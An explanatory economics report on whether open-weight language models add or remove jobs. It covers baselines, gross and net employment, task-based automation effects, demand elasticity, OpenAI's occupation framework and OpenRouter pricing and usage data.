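# Do Open Language Models Create Jobs or Displace Them?

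## What the question asks and which comparison answers it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as an answer, a translation, a summary or software. Companies train one by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the program predicts text well across an enormous body of examples. Some companies keep the model to themselves and sell access to it, while others publish it for anyone to download and run. A business has grown up around hosting published models, adapting them and building them into other products. Supporters of open release say this business creates more jobs than the models remove. Critics say a cheap, freely available model mostly speeds up the replacement of paid work.

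Each side can be right about the jobs it cites without refuting the other, because a claim about jobs depends on what one compares the present with.

### Open, open source and closed models

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine what output the model gives for a particular input, as explained in a 2024 report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Running a finished model on a user's request is called inference. Sellers usually price inference by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one.

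A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Customers send requests to servers run by the developer or by a commercial partner, such as a cloud company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their best-known models this way. An open-weight model, or open model for short, has weights that others can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama models and those of DeepSeek and Mistral.

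Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own material, such as text in a language the developer neglected. This takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. They can also run the model on their own or rented machines, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to send its records to the developer. The developer cannot take the model back. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

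"Open source AI" is a stricter term, though many people use it for any open-weight model. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully or practically share, provided they describe it. Everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

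The OECD's *AI openness* treats openness as a spectrum because there are many intermediate positions between full disclosure and none. Some developers exploit the vagueness of the term. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) discusses "openwashing", which means claiming openness for publicity while keeping access effectively closed.

For employment, the weights matter most. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses the broad definition because any firm with the weights can host a model, even without the training data, and that possibility puts pressure on prices. The loose usage does cause one error relevant to jobs. A firm may pay for a closed model and connect it to its products with a free, open source software library. A survey may then count the firm as using open source technology in its AI work, which is accurate,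 even though the firm does not use an open model.

Openness is a property of a particular release, and the same company can release both open and closed models. OpenAI, which sells closed models, released the open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025. The newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Meta, long the company most identified with open release, shipped a closed model called Muse Spark in April 2026.

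### The work around an open model

Many organisations stand between the people who train a model and the people who use it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers and extracted the business relationships described in public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They found about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, toolmakers, application builders and investors. Their map gives an idea of how widely the work is spread, but it covers open and closed models together and counts organisations rather than staff.

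For an open model, the work falls roughly into seven layers.

| Layer | What people do there | Example of a job |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Design the model and run thousands of processors for weeks or months | Research engineer at a model developer |
| Data work | Collect, label and check the material for training and testing | Annotator who grades a model's answers |
| Hosting | Run the model on servers and sell its output | Engineer who makes a model run faster on a particular chip |
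| Fine-tuning | Train a published model further for one field, language or customer | Machine-learning engineer who adapts a model to medical text |
| Tools | Write the software with which others run models or build on them | Maintainer of a software library for serving models |
| Integration | Build a model into a product or a firm's own systems | Developer who connects a customer-service assistant to an order database |
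| Support | Keep the system running, current and secure, and help its users | Technician who finds out why an update has broken a client's system |

Firms often occupy several of these layers at once. A cloud company may train models, host other developers' models and sell finished applications. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes specialized intermediaries that only process data, fine-tune, monitor or deploy. The table in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists both individual developers and companies among those who modify models, and some of that work is unpaid.

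The layers vary widely in how much they depend on openness, and hosting by independent companies depends on it most. Groq, Cerebras and Together AI can sell the output of models they did not train because the developers published the weights, and Nagle and Yue attribute the existence of these inference providers to open release. Closed models also need hosting, but the developer or its partner employs those engineers. Data work and integration go on whether a model is open or closed. A programmer who builds a customer-service assistant, for example, may switch it from a closed model to an open one and keep the same job. Even fine-tuning does not strictly need open weights, since some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an online interface. Counting the staff in all seven layers would therefore overstate the number of jobs created by open models, because many of those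 jobs would exist anyway.

### Gross, net and relative employment

The debate about AI tends to overlook the difference between gross and net changes in jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) defines gross job gains as all the jobs added at US private workplaces that opened or expanded, and gross job losses as all the jobs lost at those that closed or shrank. The net change is gains minus losses. Between December 2025 and March 2026, workplaces gained 7,381,000 jobs and lost 7,293,000, for a net change of 88,000. Counting only the gains would overstate employment growth by a factor of more than eighty.

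Even the gross figures leave out some job gains and losses. The bureau works from the total headcount at each workplace, so an office that hires ten AI engineers and cuts ten clerks in the same quarter adds nothing to either count.

Measuring the net effect of a cause requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, which a net change over time does not provide. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), written for British local development schemes, gives a simple example. Employment in an area rises from 8,000 to 20,000 over the ten years after a public scheme begins, a gross change of 12,000 jobs. If employment would have reached 15,000 without the scheme, the scheme's net effect is 5,000 jobs. If it would have fallen to 5,000, the net effect is 15,000. The observed figures are the same in both cases, so the difference in net effect comes entirely from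 the baseline, the situation with which we compare the actual one.

The net job creation of open models is the number of jobs that exist because of them minus the number that are missing because of them. Missing jobs include those that employers cut and those they would have offered but never did. Jobs that were never offered leave no dismissal notices or vacancies to count.

A count of new job titles cannot measure the net change in jobs. Suppose a firm hires its first "AI integration engineer". The firm may have renamed an existing post, or hired someone it would otherwise have hired as an ordinary software developer. In either case, the net contribution is zero. If the post is wholly new but the engineer's system allows the firm to leave three others vacant, the net contribution is minus two. The same new title appears in all three cases. Counting more titles does not help, because the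 count includes only additions. Estimating the net change would also require an estimate of the jobs eliminated or left unfilled, both at this firm and at its competitors.

Researchers who study AI and work often report a third quantity, relative employment, which compares employment in one group with employment in another. They typically rank occupations by exposure, a measure of how much AI could affect or already affects the work, and ask whether the more exposed group has done worse. If employment grows from 100 to 102 in the exposed group and from 100 to 106 in the other, relative employment in the exposed group has fallen by nearly 4%, although both groups have grown. The gap may be good evidence that something is holding the exposed group back, but it does not measure how many jobs the economy has lost, because AI may also have affected the comparison group. For example, people who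 could not find work in exposed occupations may have taken jobs in the comparison group instead.

### Two baselines

Two comparisons circulate in the public debate under the same words. One sets today's economy against a world without language models, and so measures the effect of AI as a whole. The other sets it against a world in which the same abilities exist but companies sell them only as closed models, and so measures the effect of openness. If *N* stands for employment with no language models, *C* for employment with closed models only, and *O* for employment with open and closed models together, the two are related by simple arithmetic:

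*O* − *N* = (*C* − *N*) + (*O* − *C*)

The total effect of AI on jobs is the effect closed models alone would have had plus the effect of openness. One of these effects could add jobs while the other removes them.

In an invented example, an economy has 1,000 jobs with no language models and 985 with closed models only. Adding open models could bring the total to 990 or to 980. The last row of the table starts from a different assumption, that closed models raise employment.

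| Invented case | No models | Closed only | Open and closed | Effect of AI as a whole | Effect of openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness softens the loss | 1,000 | 985 | 990 | −10 | +5 |
| Openness deepens the loss | 1,000 | 985 | 980 | −20 | −5 |
| Openness trims a gain | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,010 | +10 | −10 |

In the top row, open models add five jobs, but the economy still has ten fewer jobs than it would have had without AI. In the bottom row, AI has raised employment overall, but open release has reduced it. So evidence that AI creates or destroys jobs does not by itself show whether open release does.

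Gross figures add to the confusion. Suppose that in the top row hosting companies and toolmakers hired twelve people for work that only open models make possible, while seven jobs disappeared elsewhere because open models were cheap. A trade association could report twelve new jobs, an economist who studies openness could report a net gain of five, and a trade union could report a loss of ten, and all three would be correct about the same economy.

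Some arguments about open models and jobs confuse the effects of open models with those of AI in general. In Meta's *New research*, a sponsored article on the news site Axios, a Linux Foundation research executive calls the net impact of open source AI on the economy and workforce "reassuringly positive". The article supports this partly with a survey finding that 95% of hiring managers do not plan to reduce headcount because of AI adoption. That finding covers all kinds of AI, and it measures plans rather than actual changes in headcount. Critics make the same mistake when they blame open models for a decline in hiring that closed models could also have caused.

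Policy analysts developed a suitable method mainly for arguments about safety. The OECD recommends a "marginal" analysis, which identifies the additional risks or benefits of sharing a model's weights, compared with keeping the model closed or using other tools. The NTIA applied the same rule and excluded any benefit that arises equally from open and closed models. It also concluded that, because nobody can recall published weights, analysts must measure the effect of permitting another open release against a world that already contains the earlier ones. One more open model might therefore change employment very little, even if open models together had changed it a lot.

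In the closed-only world, many firms that now use an open model would buy a closed one instead, others would do without, and closed developers might charge more without competition from open models. Nobody can observe this world, so the obvious way to approximate it is to compare what happens around open models with what happens around closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a study of how yields in financial markets move when developers release models, illustrates the difficulty of isolating the effect of openness. Closed models tend to be nearer the frontier of ability, and Chinese laboratories tend to publish weights while many American ones do not. A difference in how yields move after open and closed releases may therefore reflect the models' quality or country of origin as much as their openness.

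Direct evidence is scarce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes specific studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models as limited. In *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, Nagle, who advises the Linux Foundation as its chief economist, lists how open models affect workers' productivity, satisfaction and patterns of work among the subjects for future research.

### What an answer has to state

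Determining whether open language models create or displace jobs requires a baseline, a territory and a period. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) sets similar requirements for British public spending proposals. Officials must compare options with business as usual, count effects on UK residents and not only on the proposal's target group, and set the number of years to be counted. For open models, the baseline is a world with only closed models if the claim is about openness, and a world without language models if the claim is about AI.

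The answer can depend on which countries are counted, because one model can affect jobs in several. In the OECD's data from spring 2025, the United States, China and France led in developing open-weight models, while the companies hosting the largest offerings were in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. A Chinese laboratory may train a model that a Dutch company hosts and a Canadian insurer uses to process claims. The hosting job counts as a gain for the Netherlands, and any claims handler the insurer does not hire counts as a loss for Canada. A country can therefore have a net gain in jobs while the world has a net loss, or the reverse.

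The period matters because job gains and losses can come at different times. A firm may hire people to install a system this year and reduce its recruitment only after it has seen that the system works. Over short periods, ordinary fluctuations in employment can also be larger than either effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a net loss of 295,000 private-sector jobs in the United States in the second quarter of 2025 and a net gain of 609,000 in the fourth.

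## How a cheaper language model can add or remove jobs

Automation rarely takes over a whole job at once, because a machine that does some of the job's tasks well may be useless for the rest. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, lists 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations. It lists 17 for software developers, including working out what users need, directing tests and repairing existing programs. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) simulated workers doing such tasks with a chatbot and estimated the time saved at each step. They concluded that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of US occupations.

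What an employer does with the saved time is a separate matter. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard account in papers from 2018 onwards, including *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, and examine how demand for labour changes when a task moves between the two or a new task is added.

### Three effects on the demand for labour

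The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over tasks that people did. Suppose an online shop connects a language model to its order records so that it can tell customers where their parcels are. The shop then needs fewer hours of staff time for the same number of customers. Businesses hand over tasks in this way. Anthropic (2025) sampled a million exchanges from August 2025 in which customers' own software called its Claude models. It classed 77% as automation, especially tasks delegated whole, and only 12% as collaboration between a person and the model. The 77% doesn't measure lost work, because some of those tasks may be ones that nobody would have paid a person to do. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that demand for labour fell in tasks more exposed to AI.

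The productivity effect raises the demand for labour. When automation lowers the cost of a product, customers may buy more of it, and people still have to do the tasks that the machine can't. A translation agency that uses a model for first drafts might halve its price. A manufacturer that used to translate only its safety warnings then orders the whole manual in nine languages, and the agency needs more people to check drafts. Other customers order the same amount and spend the savings elsewhere, which supports jobs in other industries.

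The new-task effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, is the rise in demand for labour when a technology creates new tasks for people. A bank that installs an assistant for its customers may need someone to write test questions, read samples of the answers and decide which requests must go to a member of staff. Nobody at the bank did this work before the assistant existed. A task that only moves from one worker to another can easily look like a new one. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* gives the example of a salesperson who uses AI to explore a customer dataset that might once have gone to an analyst.

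These effects don't necessarily balance. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed slower employment growth over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

### The sum for one industry

Leaving new tasks aside, a short formula combines displacement with the extra sales in the same industry:

New jobs / old jobs = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)^(−*e*)

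Here *s* is the share of labour saved on each unit of output, *c* is the fall in price as a share of the old price, and *e* is the demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. The first bracket gives the share of the original labour each unit still needs. The second, raised to the power −*e*, gives new sales as a multiple of old sales. If AI saves 30% of the labour, the price falls 12% and the elasticity is 2, the industry sells 29% more units with 70% of the labour in each. Since 0.70 × 1.29 ≈ 0.90, employment falls by about 10%.

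The formula holds only if firms pass all their savings on to customers, the elasticity stays the same as the price falls, and nothing outside the industry changes.

In an invented industry, labour makes up 60% of the cost of each unit, and AI saves 30% of that labour, or 18% of the unit cost. If the AI costs 6% of the old unit cost, the price falls by the remaining 12%, and employment holds steady only if the price elasticity of demand is about 2.8. If the AI costs 1%, the price falls by 17% and the threshold drops to about 1.9. Even if the AI were free, the threshold would be about 1.8, because wages are only part of the price. AI that costs 17% of the old unit cost is barely worth buying. It would save the same labour but lower the price by only 1%, so employment would hold only at an elasticity above 35.

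In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen derives a simpler rule, that jobs grow when the elasticity exceeds 1. This rule covers the special case in which labour is the only cost, so the price falls in proportion to the labour needed. In practice, firms also pay for rent, materials and the AI, so customers must respond more strongly to lower prices for jobs to grow.

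A 30% labour saving is large by the standard of most workplace experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts typical productivity gains from AI at 15–30% in real work settings and 20–60% in controlled studies. These gains are in output per worker, so a 30% gain reduces the time needed per unit by 23%, and a 30% reduction in time requires a gain of about 43%. Most of the studies also cover particular tasks, so the saving across an industry's whole workforce would be smaller.

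Full pass-through is the most generous of the assumptions. If firms in the invented industry kept half the saving as profit, the thresholds would rise from 2.8 to about 5.8 with the costlier AI, and from 1.9 to about 4.0 with the cheaper one. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) found that output rose in US industries more exposed to AI, while employment rose only where the AI was likely to need human collaborators. Most of the extra revenue went to profits, according to ProMarket, an online publication that presented the research. This doesn't measure pass-through, because profits can grow just because sales do, but it gives little reason to think that customers receive the whole saving.

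### When the AI itself gets cheaper

In the example so far, cheaper AI has only helped employment, because the number of automated tasks stayed the same. But a lower price also makes more tasks worth automating. Suppose automating a second task in the same industry would save another 15% of the original labour, worth 9% of the unit cost. At the higher AI price, automating it would cost 12% of the unit cost, so firms leave the task to people. When AI becomes six times cheaper, that cost falls to 2%, and firms automate the second task as well. Automating both tasks saves 45% of the original labour, and the product's price falls by 24%.

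| Demand elasticity | Costly AI, one task automated | Cheap AI, one task automated | Cheap AI, both tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 77 | 63 |
| 1 | 80 | 84 | 72 |
| 2 | 90 | 102 | 95 |
| 3 | 103 | 122 | 125 |

*Jobs remaining in the invented industry for every 100 before AI.*

Once firms respond to cheaper AI by automating the second task, the effect of the price cut on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. At a demand elasticity of 1, the price cut increases the loss from 20 jobs to 28. At an elasticity of 2, it reduces the loss from 10 jobs to 5. At about 1.6, it leaves the loss unchanged. For open models, the relevant comparison is between jobs before and after the price cut, because any effect these models have on prices occurs in an economy that already uses closed ones.

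Elasticity is also decisive in more detailed models. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 points at 8, although AI ends up doing about a third of the work in each case. At the lowest elasticity, 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs lost in an average run result from reduced hiring and 8.6 from layoffs. These results are simulated, but they show how employment can fall a long way without mass layoffs.

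When AI gets cheaper, how many more tasks firms automate depends on what other obstacles remain. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the cost of accuracy. Making a good system nearly perfect can cost far more than making it good, so firms often do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. The paper applies this reasoning to 420 tasks that involve interpreting images. It finds that a firm building a system for its own use could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for those tasks. That share rises sharply when one service spreads its development cost over every firm that does the same task, and the system then does most of each task it targets. These figures are for computer vision, and the case for applying them to language models depends on a similar relation between cost and accuracy.

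Anthropic's customers responded only weakly to price. They used Claude 0.29% less for tasks that cost 1% more than otherwise similar ones, which implies that a 10% price cut would raise use by about 3%. The quality of the model's work and the firm's ability to give it the right information seemed to matter more. This estimate can't be used as *e* in the formula, because it measures demand for AI, not for the products that firms make with it. It also covers only firms that were already paying for Claude, so it leaves out any that stayed away because of the price.

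The need to check AI output also limits automation. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (Montes de Oca, 2026) models a software team whose engineers must review what the AI produces. In its illustrative case, the team's output peaks at about 50 million tokens per engineer per month. Beyond that point, more AI output slows the team down, even if the tokens are free.

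A fall in the price of tokens does not always make finished work cheaper. If a model costs half as much per token but uses twice as many tokens per task, the firm saves nothing. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, could not establish whether the price per completed task had risen or fallen since April 2025, because the data covered too few of the relevant models.

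### What one industry's sum leaves out

When the price of a product falls, total spending on it can rise or fall. In the invented industry with the costlier AI, an elasticity of 0.5 means customers spend about 6% less in total. If they spend that money elsewhere, some of the lost jobs reappear in other industries. With an elasticity of 2, they spend about 14% more. If their incomes haven't changed, the extra money comes out of other purchases, so some of the jobs the industry keeps are offset by job losses elsewhere. The change in an industry's own employment can therefore overstate or understate job losses across the economy.

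Workers' incomes may also change, which affects spending because workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which spending depends on workers' pay, and competing firms automate more than would be best for them and their workers together. In the model, more productive AI increases this excess automation, because it strengthens each firm's reason to automate while total spending still depends on workers' pay. This result concerns firms' incentives and does not imply that productive AI makes people worse off overall, since lower prices let them buy more with the same money.

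If demand for a kind of work falls, employers may respond partly by cutting pay instead of jobs, and the formula would not capture that loss because it counts only jobs. The effect also depends on which tasks the model automates. Li and colleagues summarise an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that automating the simpler parts of an occupation raises pay and reduces employment, because the remaining work needs more expertise, and that automating the expert parts lowers pay and raises employment. A model that drafts standard letters and one that gives specialist advice could therefore save a law office the same number of hours but have opposite effects on pay.

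Finally, the formula compares two settled states and leaves out the time between them. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) observe that technical breakthroughs often arrive suddenly, while adoption and labour market changes tend to be gradual. A claims handler who loses a job this year cannot wait five years for another industry to need workers. Bessen doubts that automation will cause mass unemployment, but he warns in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) that it may force workers into disruptive moves to new industries and occupations.

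### How strongly demand responds

The best long-run evidence on elasticity comes from manufacturing. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton mills rose almost thirtyfold, but people consumed a hundred times as much cotton cloth, and employment in the mills grew. The same happened later in steel and cars. Employment eventually fell in all three industries, although productivity kept rising. The United States had over 300,000 production workers making broadwoven textiles in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

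Bessen explains the reversal by looking at what people use a product for. When cloth was expensive, most people could afford only a little clothing, so each price cut made many new purchases affordable, such as a second set of clothes or curtains. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, a further price cut added few sales. He fitted a demand curve of this kind to each industry.

| Industry | Early demand elasticity | Late demand elasticity |
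|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough, and foreign competition explains some of the later job losses in textiles and steel, but the decline in elasticity is too large to ignore. The formula's assumption of constant elasticity is therefore reasonable for one price cut but not for a century of them. Because elasticity can fall, an industry can add jobs through decades of automation and then lose jobs as automation continues.

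The historical pattern also depends on machines leaving some work for people. If a machine takes over all the labour, *s* equals 1 and the formula gives zero jobs at any elasticity. Complete automation has been rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He wrote in 2019, before language models could do long pieces of work alone, and he limited his analysis to the following ten or twenty years partly because later AI might replace people more fully.

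Language models affect software more directly than almost any other product, but demand for software has so far grown faster than developers' productivity. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculated US software output per developer, adjusted for price changes. It grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so the industry needed more developers. The United States had 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

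These figures are consistent with elastic demand, but they don't measure it. Software sales could have grown for reasons unrelated to price, such as the boom in AI spending, and the number of developers might have grown faster without language models. Three years is also a short time in which to judge a productivity trend, as Bessen acknowledges. He expects that people will still be needed in the near future to design products and check that they work, but says demand for software could be satiated, as demand for cloth was. He also thinks occupations with less elastic demand could lose many jobs.

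### OpenAI's attempt to sort occupations

In April 2026 OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT and the models behind it, tried to apply these ideas to the whole US labour market. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million jobs, by how much of the work AI could do, whether law, trust or physical presence still requires a person, and how much demand would grow if the work became cheaper. It rates a job as at high risk of automation if AI could do most of the work, no person is required, and demand would grow little. If a person is still required but demand would grow little, the job will probably be reorganised, perhaps with fewer workers. If demand would grow enough, employment may grow.

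| Group | Share of US jobs | Examples | US unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| May grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, personal financial advisers | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers | 4.5% to 5.1% |

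The examples come from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a shorter account for general readers. OpenAI's European version, *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU*, puts 14% of employment in the group with the highest potential for automation, 27% in jobs likely to reorganise, 12% in jobs that may grow and the other 47% outside these groups.

OpenAI says plainly that the 18% is not a forecast that 18% of jobs will disappear. The sorting also depends on the accuracy of its elasticities, which Richmond got by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a description of each occupation and asking how much more of its output customers would want over two or three years if the price fell by 10%. The estimates were 0.3 to 0.45 for teachers and 0.8 for home health aides, with software developers and graphic designers near the top. Richmond checked a few of the estimates against published research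 and found them broadly consistent, but describes the estimates as approximations and elasticity as the least directly observed part of the framework.

The elasticity estimates go no higher than about 1.8. In the invented industry above, employment would hold steady at roughly that elasticity if AI were free, so hardly any occupation there would grow. An occupation can grow at a lower elasticity if wages make up nearly all of its cost and the price falls almost in step with the labour saved. Small changes in these assumptions could therefore move many jobs into or out of the growing group. The sorting is unsettled, since the full framework lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, while the shorter account gives them as a plausible example of a job that will reorganise.

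Richmond checks the groups against the use of ChatGPT, which is about three times as intensive in high-risk jobs as in jobs facing less immediate change. But recorded use covers nearly the same share of working time in the high-risk group (23.8%) as in the group that may grow (22.7%). ChatGPT use therefore separates jobs that AI can help with from jobs it can't, but does little to distinguish jobs that will shrink from those that will expand. Unemployment doesn't distinguish them either, since it rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three exposed groups, compared with 0.6 points in the group facing less immediate change.

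OpenAI has a commercial interest in how the public and governments see AI's effect on work, and both the elasticities and the usage data come from its own products. Independent estimates would therefore be useful, though the framework does put nearly a fifth of US jobs at high risk. Its measures don't include the price of AI, so the shares don't show how many jobs would change groups if models became cheaper.

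## What changes when a model is released openly

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who sells the model's output and at what price. Companies that sell an open model have to compete with each other. In 2025, on OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, 16 companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered the closed model GPT-5. Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, all at the same price. Nagle and Yue, who give these examples, infer that Anthropic sets the price whoever sells the model.

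This competition can affect jobs only if it makes finished work noticeably cheaper and firms use the cheaper models. In 2025, most OpenRouter users did not use them.

### Prices and use in 2025

Nagle and Yue combined OpenRouter's records for May to September 2025 with public benchmark scores. Their main estimate is that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Open models accounted for about 20% of the platform's tokens but only about 4% of its revenue, because closed models cost about six times as much per token.

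Closed models were only slightly better than the open models in use, which averaged about 90% of the closed models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Open models also caught up quickly. In the first half of 2024, an open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on this test, and a year later it took 13. Across several tests, the usual delay was three to six months.

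Nagle and Yue found that open models received 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and test scores, so price and scores do not explain why users preferred closed models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received far more use than the open model Qwen3 235B, even though Qwen3 scored higher on tests of science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

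### The missed savings

Nagle and Yue estimate that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were both cheaper and better on public tests. For each week from June to August, they looked for closed models that had such an alternative. On average, about 92% of the closed models had one, and these models carried 79% of the closed tokens. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if every user of these models had switched:

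Saving = tokens moved × (closed price − open price)

Moving a billion input tokens from GPT-4.1 to Qwen3 235B cuts the cost from $2,000 to $180, a saving of $1,820. Nagle and Yue repeated the exercise with four different tests and three ways of choosing among suitable open models: the best performer, the cheapest and the best value for money. The savings ranged from 57% to 80% of OpenRouter's revenue, with a median of 70.6%.

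Extending the estimate from OpenRouter to the whole market is much less certain. Nagle and Yue started from figures by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which they read as spending of $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to these two numbers, which gave $26.7 billion for the second half of 2025 and $35.1 billion for the year. More than three quarters of the year's total is therefore a projection. The estimated saving of $24.8 billion is 70.6% of that total. When they assumed straight-line growth instead, the market fell to $21.2 billion and the saving to about $15 billion.

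The starting figures can be read another way. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, report that spending rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year, citing the same firm. If these are annual rates and spending kept growing exponentially at the same pace, the market for 2025 would be about $9.5 billion and the saving about $6.7 billion. Nagle and Yue also made two larger estimates of the market, from Google's token volumes and OpenAI's revenue, and they describe all three of their estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

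The calculation covers only the money users would save by switching from one model to another. It leaves out models that people run on their own machines, fine-tuned models, and what other developers learn from published weights. Nagle and Yue think the last two could be worth more than the savings they measured.

The estimate also seems too high for other reasons. Public tests may miss qualities that matter at work, such as reliability. Switching takes effort once a firm has adapted its instructions and software to one model, and a large vendor may offer legal recourse that a small hosting company does not. Nagle and Yue list these as possible reasons for staying with a closed model, along with inattention and the false belief that using an open model exposes a firm's data to competitors. Their formula also assumes that open and closed models need the same number of tokens for the same work.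 Users could also have achieved some of the saving by moving to newer, cheaper closed models.

The Linux Foundation, which Nagle advises, promotes open source software and has an interest in a high estimate of what open models are worth. But the paper also includes a much lower estimate. Nagle and Yue estimate that if open models had not existed and their users had bought the cheapest closed model of at least equal ability, those users would have spent only $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the market.

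This smaller figure is more relevant to jobs because it compares actual use with a world that has only closed models. Users did not make the $24.8 billion in savings, so those savings could not have affected employment. The smaller figure may still understate the effect of openness, since it rests on the assumption that closed models would have cost the same without competition from open ones.

### How use responds to price

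Demirer and colleagues also studied OpenRouter, along with records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and one works partly at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. They found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same score on an index of eight tests. Prices also varied more among open models. In a given week, a seller was about three times as likely to change the price of an open model as that of a closed one.

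One study measured how users respond to price by comparing companies that sell the same open model. The weights are identical, so a difference in price does not reflect a difference in the model's ability. When one seller's price was 1% lower, customers bought about 1.1% more tokens from it. Much of that increase probably came from competing sellers, so the market as a whole would respond less if all prices fell together. OpenRouter's software may also have caused some of the increase, because it can choose a seller for the user partly by price.

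Demirer and colleagues conclude that, in the short run, a general price cut would not increase token use enough to raise total spending. They say the response could be larger over several years, as firms find out what the models are good for. Their estimate, like the one from Anthropic's customers, measures demand for AI itself, so it can't be used as the elasticity in the employment formula.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's cheap, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash gained users that same month with no visible loss to other models. So did xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 in August, though one popular programming tool offered it for free. All three models are closed, but their releases suggest that cheap models can attract new uses as well as replace expensive models in existing ones. Token counts don't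 show whether people did that work before.

Many firms don't react to prices from week to week. On Azure, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. Most of the others gave over 90% of their work to one model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that these firms were trying out alternatives without relying on them.

### Open models in late 2026

Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). The company attributes the change to open models becoming good enough to work as agents, which carry out many steps of a task by calling software tools. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending.

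Open models also gained share on other platforms, though the size of their share varied. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a similar service for developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open models had 56% of Vercel's tokens in August but only 14% of estimated spending. By October, their share of tokens had passed 70% (heise online, 2026). Among the thousands of large business customers that the software company Databricks tracks, the open share was lower but more than quadrupled, from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026).

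| Platform and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73–78% | just over 25% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Databricks, November 2026 | 31% | no figure |

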